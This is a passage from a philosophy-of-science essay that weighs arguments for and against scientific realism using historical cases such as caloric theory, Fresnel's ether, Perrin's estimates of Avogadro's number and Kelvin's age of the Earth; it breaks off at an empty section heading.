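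The realist Michael Devitt (2019), in *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy*, replies that the argument concerns only well-established theories. This restriction makes it more plausible that a high share of them are true. But scientists established those theories largely because they were successful, so the false ones among them will be successful too.

Dawid and Hartmann, in *The no miracles argument without the base rate fallacy*, say that Howson's charge applies to only one of two versions of the argument, and that the version closer to Putnam's own escapes it. One can avoid the fallacy by starting from the success rate of a whole field, which is evidence about the base rate. Suppose true theories always succeed and false ones succeed 5 percent of the time. If only 1 theory in 50 were true, about 7 percent would succeed. If half of a field's theories succeed,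 then 47 percent of them must be true, as must 95 percent of the successful ones. The logic is good, but the reply requires a count of all the candidates, including the ones scientists tried and dropped, and an estimate of how often false theories succeed. Dyck (2022), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, considers the prospects of any purely probabilistic version dim.

### Drawing a fairer sample

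Critics of the pessimistic induction also object that Laudan picked his theories because they were successful and false, and took them all from before the twentieth century. In 2013 Moti Mizrahi instead collected 124 instances of the word "theory" from various sources, drew 40 with a random number generator, and sorted them.

| Status | Theories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 29 | 72% |
| Debated | 5 | 12% |
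| Abandoned | 6 | 15% |

With only 40 theories in his collection, the true share of abandoned ones could easily be between about 7 and 29 percent, but even the upper figure is far below six out of seven. The sample may favour surviving theories, though, because writers seldom mention forgotten ones.

A larger problem is that accepted theories can be false. Most scientists accepted the ether in 1880, for example. Norton notes that an American aged 20 has on average 20,319 days left to live. If they conclude every morning that today is not their last day, they will be right 20,318 times and wrong once. Norton uses this example to show that an excellent method of inference can still fail sometimes. But they would be wrong to conclude from this record that they will never die. Likewise, a list of theories that are still accepted doesn't show that they will never be abandoned.

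Ludwig Fahrbach argued in 2011 that the old theories are a poor sample because science has grown so fast. The numbers of papers and scientists have doubled every 15 to 20 years for three centuries. If the amount of work doubles every D years, the share of all work done in the last t years is 1 − 2^(−t/D).

| Period | Share of all scientific work, doubling every 15 years | Doubling every 20 years |
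|---|---|---|
| Last 20 years | 60% | 50% |
| Last 50 years | 90% | 82% |
| Last 80 years | 98% | 94% |
| Last 100 years | 99% | 97% |

The theories on Laudan's list date from the first few percent of all scientific work ever done. Fahrbach added that hardly any of the best theories of the last 50 to 80 years have been abandoned, and he expected these theories to remain stable.

But these figures count papers, which only loosely measure how severely scientists have tested a theory. Florian Müller pointed out that returns probably diminish, because basic results take less work than advances in a mature science. The replication projects also found that many recent papers report false results.

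K. Brad Wray objected in 2013 that people could have made the same argument long ago. The formula supports this, because the shares depend only on the doubling time and not on the date. A scientist in 1890 could have said that about 90 percent of all scientific work had been done since 1830, and that the theories of that period were mostly intact. Someone in 1950 could have said the same about the period since 1890. Wray says both would have been too confident, so we should not trust the argument now.

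The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Wray's reasoning treats science as equally far from the truth at every date. On that reasoning, general relativity is as likely to be abandoned by 2100 as Aristotle's crystalline spheres were in their day, even though the evidence for relativity is much better. But defenders of convergence can't simply assume that later theories are closer to the truth, since that is what they need to show.

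A better answer compares how often leading theories were abandoned in different periods. In the sixty years before 1890, scientists gave up caloric and spontaneous generation. In the sixty years before 1950, they gave up the ether and replaced Newton's law of gravity. Fewer leading theories seem to have fallen since then, but geologists abandoned fixed continents in the 1960s, and in 1957 physicists found that radioactive beta decay distinguishes left from right, which they had been confident no law of nature did. If the best theories are falling less often, that is some evidence that science is becoming more stable. Nobody has measured the rate, and it would be difficult to agree on which theories were "best" at each date.

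### Old failures against present evidence

Norton thinks the pessimistic induction is misconceived. His main objection, which he credits to Psillos, is that it ignores the evidence for present theories. It would be absurd to ask an astronomer to doubt that the Earth goes round the Sun because Ptolemy was wrong, or a chemist to doubt that burning uses oxygen because phlogiston failed. He treats past failures only as a secondary reason for caution. He is almost as critical of the no-miracles argument, because he thinks its notions of success and explanation are too vague to support a general conclusion. He thinks each science should be judged on its own evidence.

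He also finds it ironic that the pessimists use an induction to argue that scientists' inductions can't be trusted. If they are right about the best inductions people make, their own much weaker one is worthless. Vecsey goes further and concludes that realists need not answer the argument at all.

This last step seems too quick. On Psillos's reading, the pessimist only borrows the realist's assumptions to show that they lead to trouble. People also often use simple counting to find faults in more ambitious reasoning. Henrion and Fischhoff, for example, used induction to show that physicists had been overconfident about their error bars, and nobody thinks their result refutes itself.

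A physicist's stated error already reflects everything the physicist knows about the experiment, so the sensible response to the historical record was to keep the measurement and widen the error. The comparison suggests treating general relativity the same way, by starting from the evidence for it and then lowering confidence somewhat because other successful theories have fallen. The size of that adjustment is harder to estimate for theories. Bailey could use 41,000 measurements to work out how much wider the error bars for constants should be, while the available data on theories are a dozen hand-picked failures and a random sample of 40.

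## What survives when a theory is replaced

Scientists who give up a theory seldom give up everything in it. Physicists dropped the ether but kept Fresnel's equations. Selective realists answer Laudan's list of successful but abandoned theories by arguing that the parts that produced the successes were roughly true and that later scientists kept them. If so, the number of true claims could grow even while scientists kept replacing theories.

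Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos developed this position independently in the early 1990s. Kitcher distinguished a theory's working posits, which scientists rely on when they use the theory to solve problems, from things that merely seem to have to exist if the theory is true. He put the ether in the second group. Psillos thought this looked like sorting with hindsight, since the things classed as dispensable are the ones scientists later abandoned. In *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, Psillos (1999) starts instead from a particular success, such as Fresnel's bright spot, and asks which assumptions the prediction needed. Newton's claim that the centre of mass of the universe is at absolute rest, for example, does not seem to have contributed to any of his predictions.

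A historian then has to check whether later theories retain the assumptions needed for the earlier theory's success. Psillos grants that Laudan is right if scientists now reject them. He considers the caloric and optical ether theories the hard cases because both belonged to mature sciences and made genuine predictions.

### Caloric and the speed of sound

In the 1780s the chemist Antoine Lavoisier described heat as a fluid, caloric, whose fine particles repel one another. In his theory, a body that absorbs caloric gets hotter and expands. Caloric cannot be created or destroyed, but it can become latent, meaning that it binds to the body's matter and stops affecting a thermometer. This explained why boiling water takes in heat without getting hotter.

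The success that philosophers discuss most concerns sound. Newton calculated its speed from the pressure and density of air and got 979 English feet per second, while measurements gave about 1,142. Finn's *Laplace and the Speed of Sound* (1964) recounts how Newton closed the gap by supposing that particles of air fill a tenth of the distance between them and that sound crosses them instantly. This raised his figure to 1,088, and he thought water vapour might account for the rest. Later mathematicians rejected this explanation but did no better. Leonhard Euler's best figure in 1759 was 894, and he admitted that nobody knew the cause of the discrepancy.

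By 1802, Pierre-Simon Laplace had explained why sound travels faster than Newton calculated. A sound wave compresses the air, which warms it, and the heat has no time to escape before the air expands again. The warming raises the pressure, so the air resists compression more than Newton thought.

The size of the correction depends on two quantities that experimenters can measure. Let Cₚ be the heat that warms a given amount of air by one degree while the air is free to expand, and Cᵥ the heat that does so in a closed container. At a temperature T, counted from absolute zero, raising the pressure by a small fraction dp/p at fixed volume warms the air by T × dp/p and so takes Cᵥ × T × dp/p of heat. Raising the volume by a small fraction dv/v at fixed pressure takes Cₚ × T × dv/v. If no heat gets in or out, the two amounts must add up to zero:

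Cᵥ × dp/p + Cₚ × dv/v = 0, so dp/p = −(Cₚ/Cᵥ) × dv/v

Newton had in effect assumed dp/p = −dv/v, which understates the stiffness of air by a factor of Cₚ/Cᵥ, about 1.4. The speed of sound is proportional to the square root of the stiffness, so it is higher than he calculated by a factor of √1.4, or 1.18. At the freezing point of water, this correction raises his result from 280 metres per second to 331, the measured value.

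### Whether Laplace needed heat to be a substance

Laplace's derivation of the speed of sound needs Newton's formula for waves, the law relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, the two specific heats, and the assumption that no heat escapes. It works whether heat is a fluid or a motion of particles, and it doesn't need heat to be conserved. Caloric theorists thought that squeezing air releases caloric already in it, while physicists now think that the work of squeezing warms the air, but the algebra is the same.

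Laplace's own route to this result was less direct. According to Finn, he had no good measurement of the ratio Cₚ/Cᵥ for two decades, and meanwhile calculated it from one theory of caloric after another.

| Year | How Laplace got the correction | Calculated speed (m/s) | Measured speed he used (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816 | Caloric in air rises by 24% when pressure rises by 36%, so the ratio is 36/24, or 1.5 | 345.4 | 337.2 |
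| 1822 | Pressure varies as the square of the free caloric around each molecule, and some caloric turns latent | 358 | 337.2 |
| 1823 | A direct measurement of the ratio, 1.3748 | 337.7 | 340.9 |

The 24 percent in the first row came from a faulty experiment. The true figure was 36 percent, which by the same reasoning would have given a ratio of 1 and no correction. Laplace left the 1822 calculation unfinished, and Finn completed it to get the 358. Finn regards the 1823 result as essentially independent of any theory of heat, and Siméon Poisson made a similar calculation that year without committing himself to one.

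Psillos concludes that the caloric theorists' well-supported laws did not depend on heat being a material fluid, and that the leading theorists knew this. Laplace and Lavoisier had pointed out in the 1780s that a measurement of specific heat means the same thing whatever heat is. Psillos thinks that they and the engineer Sadi Carnot treated the idea of a fluid as speculation.

Chang (2003) disagrees in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, arguing that beliefs about the properties of material caloric, which later physicists rejected, were central to the theory's successes. Besides correcting Newton's figure for the speed of sound, the theory's supporters explained why bodies expand when heated by the mutual repulsion of caloric particles, and why compressed air warms by the release of latent caloric. The Victorian historian of science William Whewell judged that Laplace's hypothesis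 about gases went "entirely upon the materiality" of heat. He quoted the physicist André-Marie Ampère, who thought it contradictory to treat heat as a vibration and also give it the power to push particles apart.

Psillos seems to be right about the 1823 calculation of the speed of sound, and Chang about the earlier ones. A realist can discount the earlier ones, since Finn shows that Laplace tailored his theories to the data. But caloric may still have led Laplace to look for the missing speed in the heating of air, and a false idea that leads people to true ones is a problem for anyone who treats success as a sign of truth.

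The evidence about what the caloric theorists believed is also mixed. Lavoisier wrote in 1785 that one can hardly think about heat without admitting a special fluid. Cañas traces philosophers' disagreement to rival reconstructions of what Lavoisier and the chemist Joseph Black said on this point. In *A Frame Theoretic Analysis of Two Rival Conceptions of Heat*, Votsis and Schurz (2011) compared the claims that seem to have produced the caloric theory's successes with those of its successor, the kinetic theory. They found most support for the view that only structure survives, which philosophers developed mainly from the history of optics.

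### From Fresnel's ether to Maxwell's field

When light reaches a sheet of glass, some of it bounces off. Fresnel worked out how much in the early 1820s. Consider light that vibrates parallel to the surface. Let i be the angle between the incoming ray and the perpendicular to the glass, t the same angle for the ray inside, and n the factor by which glass slows light. If the incoming wave has a height of 1, the height of the reflected wave is

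r = (cos i − n cos t) / (cos i + n cos t)

A minus sign means the reflected wave is upside down, and r² is the share of light reflected. For glass with n = 1.5 and a ray coming straight in, r is −0.2, so 4 percent is reflected. At 60 degrees, 18 percent is reflected, which is why a window looks more like a mirror from the side.

Fresnel thought of light as a sideways movement of the ether. He assumed that the ether on the two sides of the surface moves together there, so that if s is the height of the wave inside the glass,

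1 + r = s

He also assumed that no energy goes missing at the surface, and that the ether is n² times as dense in glass as in air. This gives

cos i × (1 − r²) = n cos t × s²

Dividing this equation by the one before leaves

cos i × (1 − r) = n cos t × s

and putting 1 + r in place of s gives the formula for r.

In Maxwell's theory, light is a travelling pattern of electric and magnetic fields. The electric field along the surface must be the same on both sides, which gives 1 + r = s. The magnetic field along the surface must also match. For the same electric field, the magnetic field is n times as strong in glass, and its component along the surface is proportional to the cosine of the ray's angle. So cos i × (1 − r) = n cos t × s. These are the same two equations Fresnel reached, so they give the same formula for r.

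| | Fresnel | Maxwell |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the wave | How far the ether moves | Strength of the electric field |
| n² | Density of the ether in glass | Response of glass to an electric field |
| First condition | The ether moves together at the surface | The electric fields match |
| Second condition | No energy goes missing | The magnetic fields match |

Maxwell himself believed that the fields were states of a medium, the ether. Physicists gave up the ether only after Einstein's work of 1905, and they did not have to change the formula again when they did.

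Whether physicists gave up the ether completely depends partly on what the word referred to. Psillos holds that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along. On his account, a term refers to whatever fits the core causal description that scientists gave for it, and nineteenth-century physicists needed the ether to carry light waves and to store their energy between source and receiver. The field does both. He regards detailed elastic-solid accounts of the ether as models that physicists used to explore an unknown structure. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, warns that vocabulary can mislead, since physicists can keep a word through a radical change or drop one when little has changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), the ether has more in common with the modern field than modern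 atoms have with the indivisible particles of antiquity.

Maxwell would have disagreed with Psillos about the core of the description. Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, quotes Maxwell's argument that when energy travels from one body to another, "there must be a medium or substance in which the energy exists" on the way. Stanford argues that the best physicist in the field got the core wrong by Psillos's standards, so people today may be equally wrong about the cores of their own theories.

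### Structural realism

In 1900 the mathematician Henri Poincaré used Fresnel's equations to answer people who were calling science bankrupt, arguing that something of each theory remains. He held that the equations stayed true because they express relations between things, and that scientists can know these relations even though they cannot know what the things are. He considered "motion" and "electric current" only images that scientists put in place of objects that will always be hidden from us.

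John Worrall revived this view in 1989 as structural realism. From Fresnel to Maxwell, he wrote, "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content". He recommended believing that the mathematical structure of successful theories describes the world, while withholding belief from their accounts of what the world contains. He called this "the best of both worlds" because it explains why the theories succeed and is not undermined by the rejection of the ether.

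Structure can also survive outside mathematical physics. Phlogiston chemists and Lavoisier disagreed about what burning is, but both classed burning, breathing and the rusting of metals as one kind of process and the smelting of ore as its reverse.

Few theories pass on their equations as neatly as Fresnel's did. Newton's law survives only as a limit of Einstein's. Stanford gives an even less tidy case. In 1897 Francis Galton proposed that a child gets a quarter of its hereditary material directly from each parent, a sixteenth directly from each grandparent, and so on back through the generations. Geneticists can recover his fractions as averages for a freely breeding population without natural selection, but they don't think the fractions describe how inheritance works. A structural realist could still say that the equation survived, but structural realism would then amount to little more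 than the claim that old formulas will turn up somewhere in later science.

In 1901 the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann defended atoms against colleagues who wanted to keep only the equations, because hypotheses about hidden things had so often failed. He argued that if this record is a reason to distrust atoms, it is also a reason to distrust equations, unless the equations have in fact survived. And if survival is what counts, there is no reason to look for it only among equations.

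### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a deeper objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that people know only the structure of the physical world. For Russell, two collections have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that a relation holds between members of the first exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the second. The two relations need not resemble each other.

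Newman noticed that, because logicians count any list of pairs as a relation, a group of things has a given structure as long as it has the right number of members. Suppose a physicist asserts that some relation arranges four hidden particles in a chain. If we call the particles a, b, c and d in any order, the relation that holds only between a and b, b and c, and c and d arranges them in a chain. That relation exists whatever the particles are like, so we learn from the assertion only that there are four of them.

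The same problem affects a more careful version of structural realism, which Worrall later adopted. This version replaces every term for something unobservable in a theory with "something", so that "electrons leave tracks in cloud chambers" becomes "there are things of some kind that leave tracks in cloud chambers". The result, called a Ramsey sentence after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, has the same observable consequences as the theory. But if those consequences are true and there are enough unobservable things, some choice of kinds and relations will make the Ramsey sentence true. Someone who believes it is therefore committed only to the theory's empirical adequacy, in van Fraassen's sense, and to a claim about how many things exist.

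Structural realists can reply that only genuine physical relations should count, not arbitrary lists. That would block Newman's objection, but they would then have to say which relations are genuine, and that takes knowledge of more than structure. Miller's minnesotan and arizonan weather raised the same problem for truthlikeness. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues instead that Newman has not shown that structural claims are uninformative, and that they may be the most anyone can hope for.

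Fresnel's formula is informative, since it gives the share of light that glass reflects at each angle, but van Fraassen can accept that too. The structural realist also claims that the quantities behind the formula really stand in the relations it gives, and Newman's objection applies to this further claim.

### Which assumptions deserve belief

Selective realists who want to believe more than equations need a rule for picking out the assumptions that deserve credit. Psillos offered one in 1999. An assumption H earns credit for a successful prediction if

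- the other assumptions in the derivation do not yield the prediction without H, and
- no other available assumption that is consistent with the rest could take H's place.

He added that a substitute counts only if scientists have independent reasons for it, because anyone can construct a replacement by writing the prediction into it.

Timothy Lyons criticized the second condition in 2006. He argued that whether somebody could have used a different assumption has no bearing on whether H contributed to the prediction. The condition is also vague, because Psillos doesn't specify when the substitute has to be available or what makes it good enough. Lyons suggested giving credit to whatever scientists actually used. His rule is easier to apply, but it creates a problem for realists, because scientists have used many assumptions that turned out to be false.

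Peter Vickers in 2017 and Mario Alai in 2021 repaired the condition. On their version, H does not deserve belief if it contributes to a derivation only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough. Laplace may have reasoned that squeezing air forces out a fluid that warms it. That implies that squeezing air warms it, and the derivation needs nothing more, so his success supports the weaker claim and not the existence of the fluid. Alai defends the rule on grounds of economy, arguing that an effect justifies belief only in the weakest assumption that explains it. Vickers also puts the burden of proof on the critic, who has to produce a false assumption that no weaker one could replace.

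It is hard to know how far to weaken the assumptions behind a result. Fresnel's result needs only some quantity that matches across the surface, not a moving ether, and arguably it needs only the equations. Vickers noticed that his rule may lead realists to structural realism, which faces Newman's objection. Alai denies that every assumption can be weakened that far. Dean Peters objected in 2014 that the rule neglects the way theories unify results. Scientists value a single idea that explains many results, and looking for the weakest claim behind each result separately may lose the idea that connects them.

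According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dana Tulodziecki argued against the rule in 2021 using the miasma theory of disease. Many Victorian doctors believed that rotting matter gives off a poisonous air, or miasma, which causes cholera and other diseases. They expected cholera to be worst on low ground beside foul rivers and to decline when towns removed their filth. Both predictions were correct. After London's epidemic of 1849, the statistician William Farr found that the death rate fell steadily with height above the Thames, from about 100 per 10,000 people near the river to fewer than 20 at a hundred feet. London then built sewers, largely to get rid of the smell. The city's last great cholera outbreak, in 1866, struck a part of the East End that the new system did not yet serve.

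Cholera spreads mainly through contaminated water, and people in the low-lying districts tended to drink the dirtiest. A defender of the rule can fairly say that the doctors' success with sewers required only the weaker claim that something in filth causes disease, which is true. This answer works less well for Farr's finding, since he expected fewer deaths on higher ground because he thought the poisonous air was thinner there. Weakened to "something harmful is more common on low ground", his assumption does little more than restate what he found. A realist could also reply that Farr fitted his rule to the deaths of 1849, so it was not a novel prediction.

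Tulodziecki's case therefore doesn't clearly refute the rule. But the weaker claim leaves out how the disease spreads, which was the theory's main subject. A doctor in 1850 would also have had little reason to give up the claim about air and keep the one about filth, since the air seemed to be responsible for the theory's success.

### The problem of hindsight

Kyle Stanford thinks this difficulty undermines selective realism in general. He argued in 2006 that its defenders call a part of an old theory true because today's theory contains it, and also rely on today's theory to judge which part produced the old theory's success. The two judgments will then agree whether or not today's theory is true. The Renaissance geographer who judged earlier estimates of the Earth's size by Ptolemy's figure was in a similar position.

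Psillos had already replied to a version of this charge in 1999. He wrote that scientists themselves distinguish, at the time, between the parts of their theories they believe and the parts they treat as speculative, and that the parts they believe tend to be the ones that survive.

Stanford answers with examples of scientists who misjudged which parts of their theories would survive. Maxwell insisted that light waves needed a material medium, and Lavoisier that heat was a fluid. The biologist August Weismann argued in 1892 that different kinds of cell must contain different hereditary material, because otherwise they could not differ. But nearly all the cells in a body carry the same DNA and use different parts of it. Stanford says realists need a method that would have worked in advance, because they want to know which parts of present theories to trust.

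In 2009 Psillos gave a better answer, which doesn't rely on the scientists' opinions. A historian can take an old theory, ignore what replaced it, and work out which assumptions its successful predictions needed. The historian can then check separately whether later scientists kept those assumptions. For example, physicists before Einstein knew that Newton's law of attraction accounted for most of the drift of Mercury's orbit, and Einstein later made sure that his theory reproduced that law.

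This seems right for derivations. Nobody needs modern physics to see that the 1823 calculation of the speed of sound has no premise about what heat is, and Poisson's version shows that a physicist could leave the question open at the time. Likewise, a physicist in 1880 could have derived Fresnel's formula from Maxwell's equations step by step and found no premise about the material of the ether. Maxwell was wrong about what had to exist for his equations to make sense, and he could have avoided the mistake by asking which assumptions he used.

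But a method that considers only the steps of a derivation will justify believing rather little. Using it, Maxwell would have trusted his equations and the matching of fields at a surface, and suspended judgment about the medium. Physicists applying it to general relativity would trust the equations that give Mercury's 43″ and leave open whether spacetime is really curved. Psillos wants to believe more than that. His method also protects the realist only from using hindsight to choose the working parts. Someone still has to apply it to a fair sample of old theories and count how often the working parts survived, and philosophers have mostly argued over the same few cases.

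### Survival and truth

Even a high survival rate would not show that the surviving parts are true. This is Chang's second objection to Psillos, who agrees that a further argument is needed. Psillos argues that if a growing body of claims keeps surviving and producing successes, the best explanation is that the claims are largely true.

Old results may also survive because scientists build new theories to preserve them. Niels Bohr required quantum physics to agree with classical physics for large systems, and Einstein did much the same with Newton's law. Stemeroff (2022) notes that one could regard the survival of structure as, in Psillos's phrase, "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice" unless that structure marks a way in which both theories represent the same reality.

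Fresnel's formula is a rare case of a result that survived without anyone arranging it. Maxwell based his equations on experiments with electricity and magnetism, not on the reflection of light, yet the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz derived the formula from them in 1875. This is better evidence that Fresnel was right about something than any number of limits that physicists arranged on purpose.

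In *Cosmology as Representation*, Profumo (2026) applies a version of the structural view to the standard model of cosmology, which physicists still hold. Since nobody knows which theory will replace it, Profumo compares different models that fit current observations and trusts only the patterns they share, such as how strongly observations at different points are correlated and how well any possible data could tell two models apart. For example, the evidence for dark matter directly establishes a mismatch between the matter astronomers can see and the gravity they detect, but it does not settle whether an unknown particle is responsible. On this view, cosmology progresses by refining such patterns rather than by converging on a fixed account of what exists.

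This avoids Stanford's charge of hindsight because it doesn't judge anything by a later theory. To do so, Profumo gives up most of what convergent realists hope for. The resulting position is close to van Fraassen's, although Profumo holds that the patterns are objective features of the world. The method also compares only existing models, and a feature they all share could be missing from one nobody has thought of.

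## Agreement among methods, and alternatives nobody considered

Lorentz's derivation of Fresnel's formula is good evidence because Maxwell had not designed his equations to produce it. Agreement among independent measurements is evidence for a similar reason. Each method can go wrong in its own way, and unrelated mistakes are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer.

Suppose that sound methods always agree, and that a faulty method has a 1 in 10 chance of giving an answer close to another faulty method's. If five methods are all faulty for unrelated reasons, the other four will agree with the first only once in 10,000 times. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the methods were all sound or all faulty should therefore be 99.99 percent sure that they are sound after seeing all five agree.

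If faulty methods also have a 20 percent chance of all relying on the same false assumption, and so giving the same wrong answer, five of them will agree with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0001, or just over 20 percent.

| Methods that agree | Confidence if faults are unrelated | Confidence with a 20% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 78% |
| 3 | 99% | 83% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 83% |
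| 10 | over 99.9999% | 83% |

Once three methods agree, agreement from another adds almost no support unless it makes a fault common to all of them less likely. This is why the radar engineers' value for the speed of light was stronger evidence than another optical measurement would have been.

### Counting the molecules in a mole

Nineteenth-century chemists knew the relative weights of atoms, for example that an oxygen atom weighs 16 times as much as a hydrogen atom. But as the French physicist Jean Perrin explained in *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* (1926), his Nobel lecture, their formulas would be the same if every atom were a thousand times smaller. A chemist like Berthelot could use the formulas without believing in atoms. To show that atoms have a definite size, scientists had to find Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a mole of any substance (as many as in 32 grams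 of oxygen).

Physicists had estimated Avogadro's number from the viscosity of gases, which depends on how far molecules travel between collisions and therefore on their size. The answers ranged from 40 to 120 × 10²². Better measurements could not narrow the range much, because the calculation treated molecules as simple elastic balls. Perrin thought scientists would be convinced only if entirely different methods gave the same number.

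Perrin's own best-known method used Brownian motion, the constant jittering of microscopic grains in a liquid. If molecules cause the jitter by hitting the grains, the grains should behave like huge molecules. Air gets thinner with height, and a gas of heavier molecules thins faster. Oxygen at 0°C would halve in density every 5 km. Perrin spent months centrifuging a kilogram of gamboge, a yellow resin, to get a few tenths of a gram of grains of equal size, about 0.00075 mm across. Under the microscope, the number of grains in a drop of liquid halved with every 0.006 mm of height.

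Round figures are enough to show how this gives N:

- 5 km is about 830 million times 0.006 mm, so a grain in water weighs about 830 million times as much as an oxygen molecule.
- A grain of that size and 1.2 times as dense as water weighs about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams in water, allowing for buoyancy.
- An oxygen molecule therefore weighs about 5.3 × 10⁻²³ grams, and 32 grams of oxygen contain about 60 × 10²² molecules.

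Perrin's careful measurements gave 68 × 10²² for Avogadro's number, N. When he changed the resin, the liquid, the temperature and the mass of the grains (by a factor of 50), N stayed the same within his margin of error.

A different method used how far a grain wanders. Albert Einstein and the Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski had shown that the average of the squared distance a grain moves along a line in time t is

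RTt / (3πηaN)

where R is the gas constant, T the temperature, η the liquid's viscosity and a the grain's radius. Perrin could measure everything except N. Einstein had also predicted how fast the grains should rotate, but had not expected anyone to check, since a grain 0.001 mm across turns about 8 degrees in a hundredth of a second. Perrin made grains 13 times wider, which turn more slowly, and tracked small bubbles inside them.

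| Method | N (× 10²²) | Error against today's value |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases (older estimates) | 40–120 | −34% to +99% |
| Thinning of grains with height | 68 | +13% |
| Compression of crowded grains | 62 | +3% |
| Chance variations in how crowded grains are | 60 | 0% |
| Wandering of grains | 64 | +6% |
| Rotation of grains | 65 | +8% |
| Cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point | 75 | +25% |
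| Blueness of the sky | 65 | +8% |
| Light scattered by gases in the laboratory | 65 | +8% |
| Radiation from hot bodies | 64 | +6% |
| Electric charge on droplets | 61 | +1% |
| Counting helium atoms from radioactivity | 62–70 | +3% to +16% |

Today's value is 60.2 × 10²², which physicists fixed by definition in 2019. Every method after the first came within 25 percent of it.

The errors were probably not entirely independent, though. Apart from the 60, which is almost exactly right, all ten of the later results are too high. If each were equally likely to be high or low, that would happen about one time in 1,000. Part of the reason may be that physicists expected a value near Perrin's early 68. Perrin reports in *Atoms* (1913) that Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge implied a value of 59, only 2 percent too low. Perrin distrusted Millikan's correction for tiny droplets in air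 and asked Roux, a physicist in his laboratory, to repeat the work. Roux got 69, give or take 5 percent. Perrin then used Roux's findings to raise Millikan's figure to 65, and adopted 67 for the method.

Einstein's case was more innocent. He had also calculated N from how much dissolved sugar thickens water, and first got about 21 × 10²². When measurements by Perrin's student Jacques Bancelin didn't fit the theory, Einstein asked a colleague to look for a mistake, and the colleague found one in the algebra. According to the Einstein Papers Project's *Dissertation on Molecular Dimensions*, the corrected calculation gave 65.6 × 10²², and Bancelin later got 70 × 10²². People look harder for mistakes when a result disagrees with others, but the algebra was wrong regardless of what answer anyone expected.

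A bias of 10 or 15 percent does little to weaken the case that atoms exist. If matter were continuous, there would be no reason for estimates of Avogadro's number from the blueness of the sky and the jittering of resin grains to agree even to within a factor of a thousand. Most of the methods use the kinetic theory of heat, so a fault in that theory could have affected all of those. But counting helium atoms one by one doesn't require the theory, and neither does measuring the charge on droplets, so a fault shared by every method is hard to imagine.

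The agreement persuaded most of the doubters. The philosopher André Lalande wrote in 1913 that the experiments "prove conclusively that the atoms are physical realities" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent of atoms, accepted them in 1909. Poincaré, who had written in 1900 that nature would always hide the real objects from us, accepted the chemist's atom as a reality in 1912. Pierre Duhem and Ernst Mach remained unconvinced. Van Fraassen has since argued that Perrin gave physicists ways to measure quantities in the theory that they could not measure before, rather than proving that atoms exist.

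Perrin's book also reports an agreement that turned out to be mistaken. The physicist Pierre Weiss had found that the magnetic strengths of seven metals' atoms were all whole-number multiples of one small unit. Walther Ritz had proposed, from the spectrum of hydrogen, that atoms contain identical tiny magnets. Perrin reported these "magnetons" as a new universal constituent of matter. But physicists later found that the natural unit of atomic magnetism is about five times larger than Weiss's, and that Ritz's magnets do not exist. Only two lines of evidence supported the magneton, and neither was a severe test, since rough measurements are easy to fit with whole-number multiples of a small enough unit.

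### The age of the Earth

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated how long the Earth had been cooling. He assumed that it had solidified at about 7,000°F throughout, and that heat had since escaped only by conduction through rock that did not move. Under these assumptions, the surface cooled at once and the cooling spread slowly downward.

In mines and boreholes the temperature rises by about 1°F for every 50 feet of depth. At that rate it would reach 7,000°F at 350,000 feet, or about 107 km, so that is roughly how deep the chill has gone. The depth grows with the square root of the time, according to

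depth² = πκt

where κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock, about 400 square feet a year. The age is then 350,000² / (π × 400), or 97.5 million years. Kelvin published 98 million. He knew that his data were rough, and allowed anything from 20 to 400 million. Burchfield (1975), in *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth*, traces how the estimate changed.

| Year | Kelvin's estimate (millions of years) |
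|---|---|
| 1862 | 98, with limits of 20 and 400 |
| 1868 | no more than 100 for life on Earth |
| 1876 | no more than 50 |
| 1881 | 20 to 50 |
| 1897 | 20 to 40, probably nearer 20 |

The range narrowed, as it would if the measurements were improving. But the Earth is about 4,500 million years old, so the figure of 98 million years was too low by a factor of 46, and the 24 million that Kelvin favoured in 1897 by a factor of nearly 190.

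Other methods seemed to confirm Kelvin's result. He argued that the Sun could get its energy only from gravity, which heats matter as it falls together, and that this could have kept it shining for at most 100 million years, a limit he later cut to about 20 million. Geologists divided the total thickness of the rock layers by the rate at which sediment builds up, and the French geologist Albert de Lapparent got 67 to 90 million years this way in 1890. In 1899 the Irish geologist John Joly divided the sodium in the sea by the amount that rivers add each year and got 90 to 99 million years.

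The American geologist Warren Upham, comparing several estimates of the Earth's age in the 1890s, wrote that geologists were "much impressed and convinced of their approximate truth by their somewhat good agreement". But Burchfield shows that few of the estimates were independent. Many geologists assumed that Kelvin was roughly right and chose values for uncertain quantities accordingly. For years people cited the geologist Archibald Geikie as a separate authority for 100 million years, although he had taken the figure from Kelvin.

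The estimate depended heavily on the assumptions. Samuel Haughton had calculated about 1,500 million years from the thickness of the rocks. Alfred Russel Wallace used the same basic data but assumed that sediment settles in a narrow strip along the coast, where it would pile up much faster, and got 28 million.

Two estimates could also agree even though the reasons behind them conflicted. The physicist Peter Guthrie Tait and the astronomer Simon Newcomb both arrived at about 10 million years. Tait relied on the Earth's cooling and the tides, but thought the Sun could have shone for 100 million years or more. Newcomb relied on the Sun, but thought the Earth's crust might be 1,000 million years old. Their contemporaries cited the matching numbers as confirmation.

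The best estimate of the rocks' age was an outlier. In 1896 John Goodchild, a museum curator in Edinburgh, estimated that the Cambrian period began just over 700 million years ago. The modern figure is about 540 million years.

### Perry's objection

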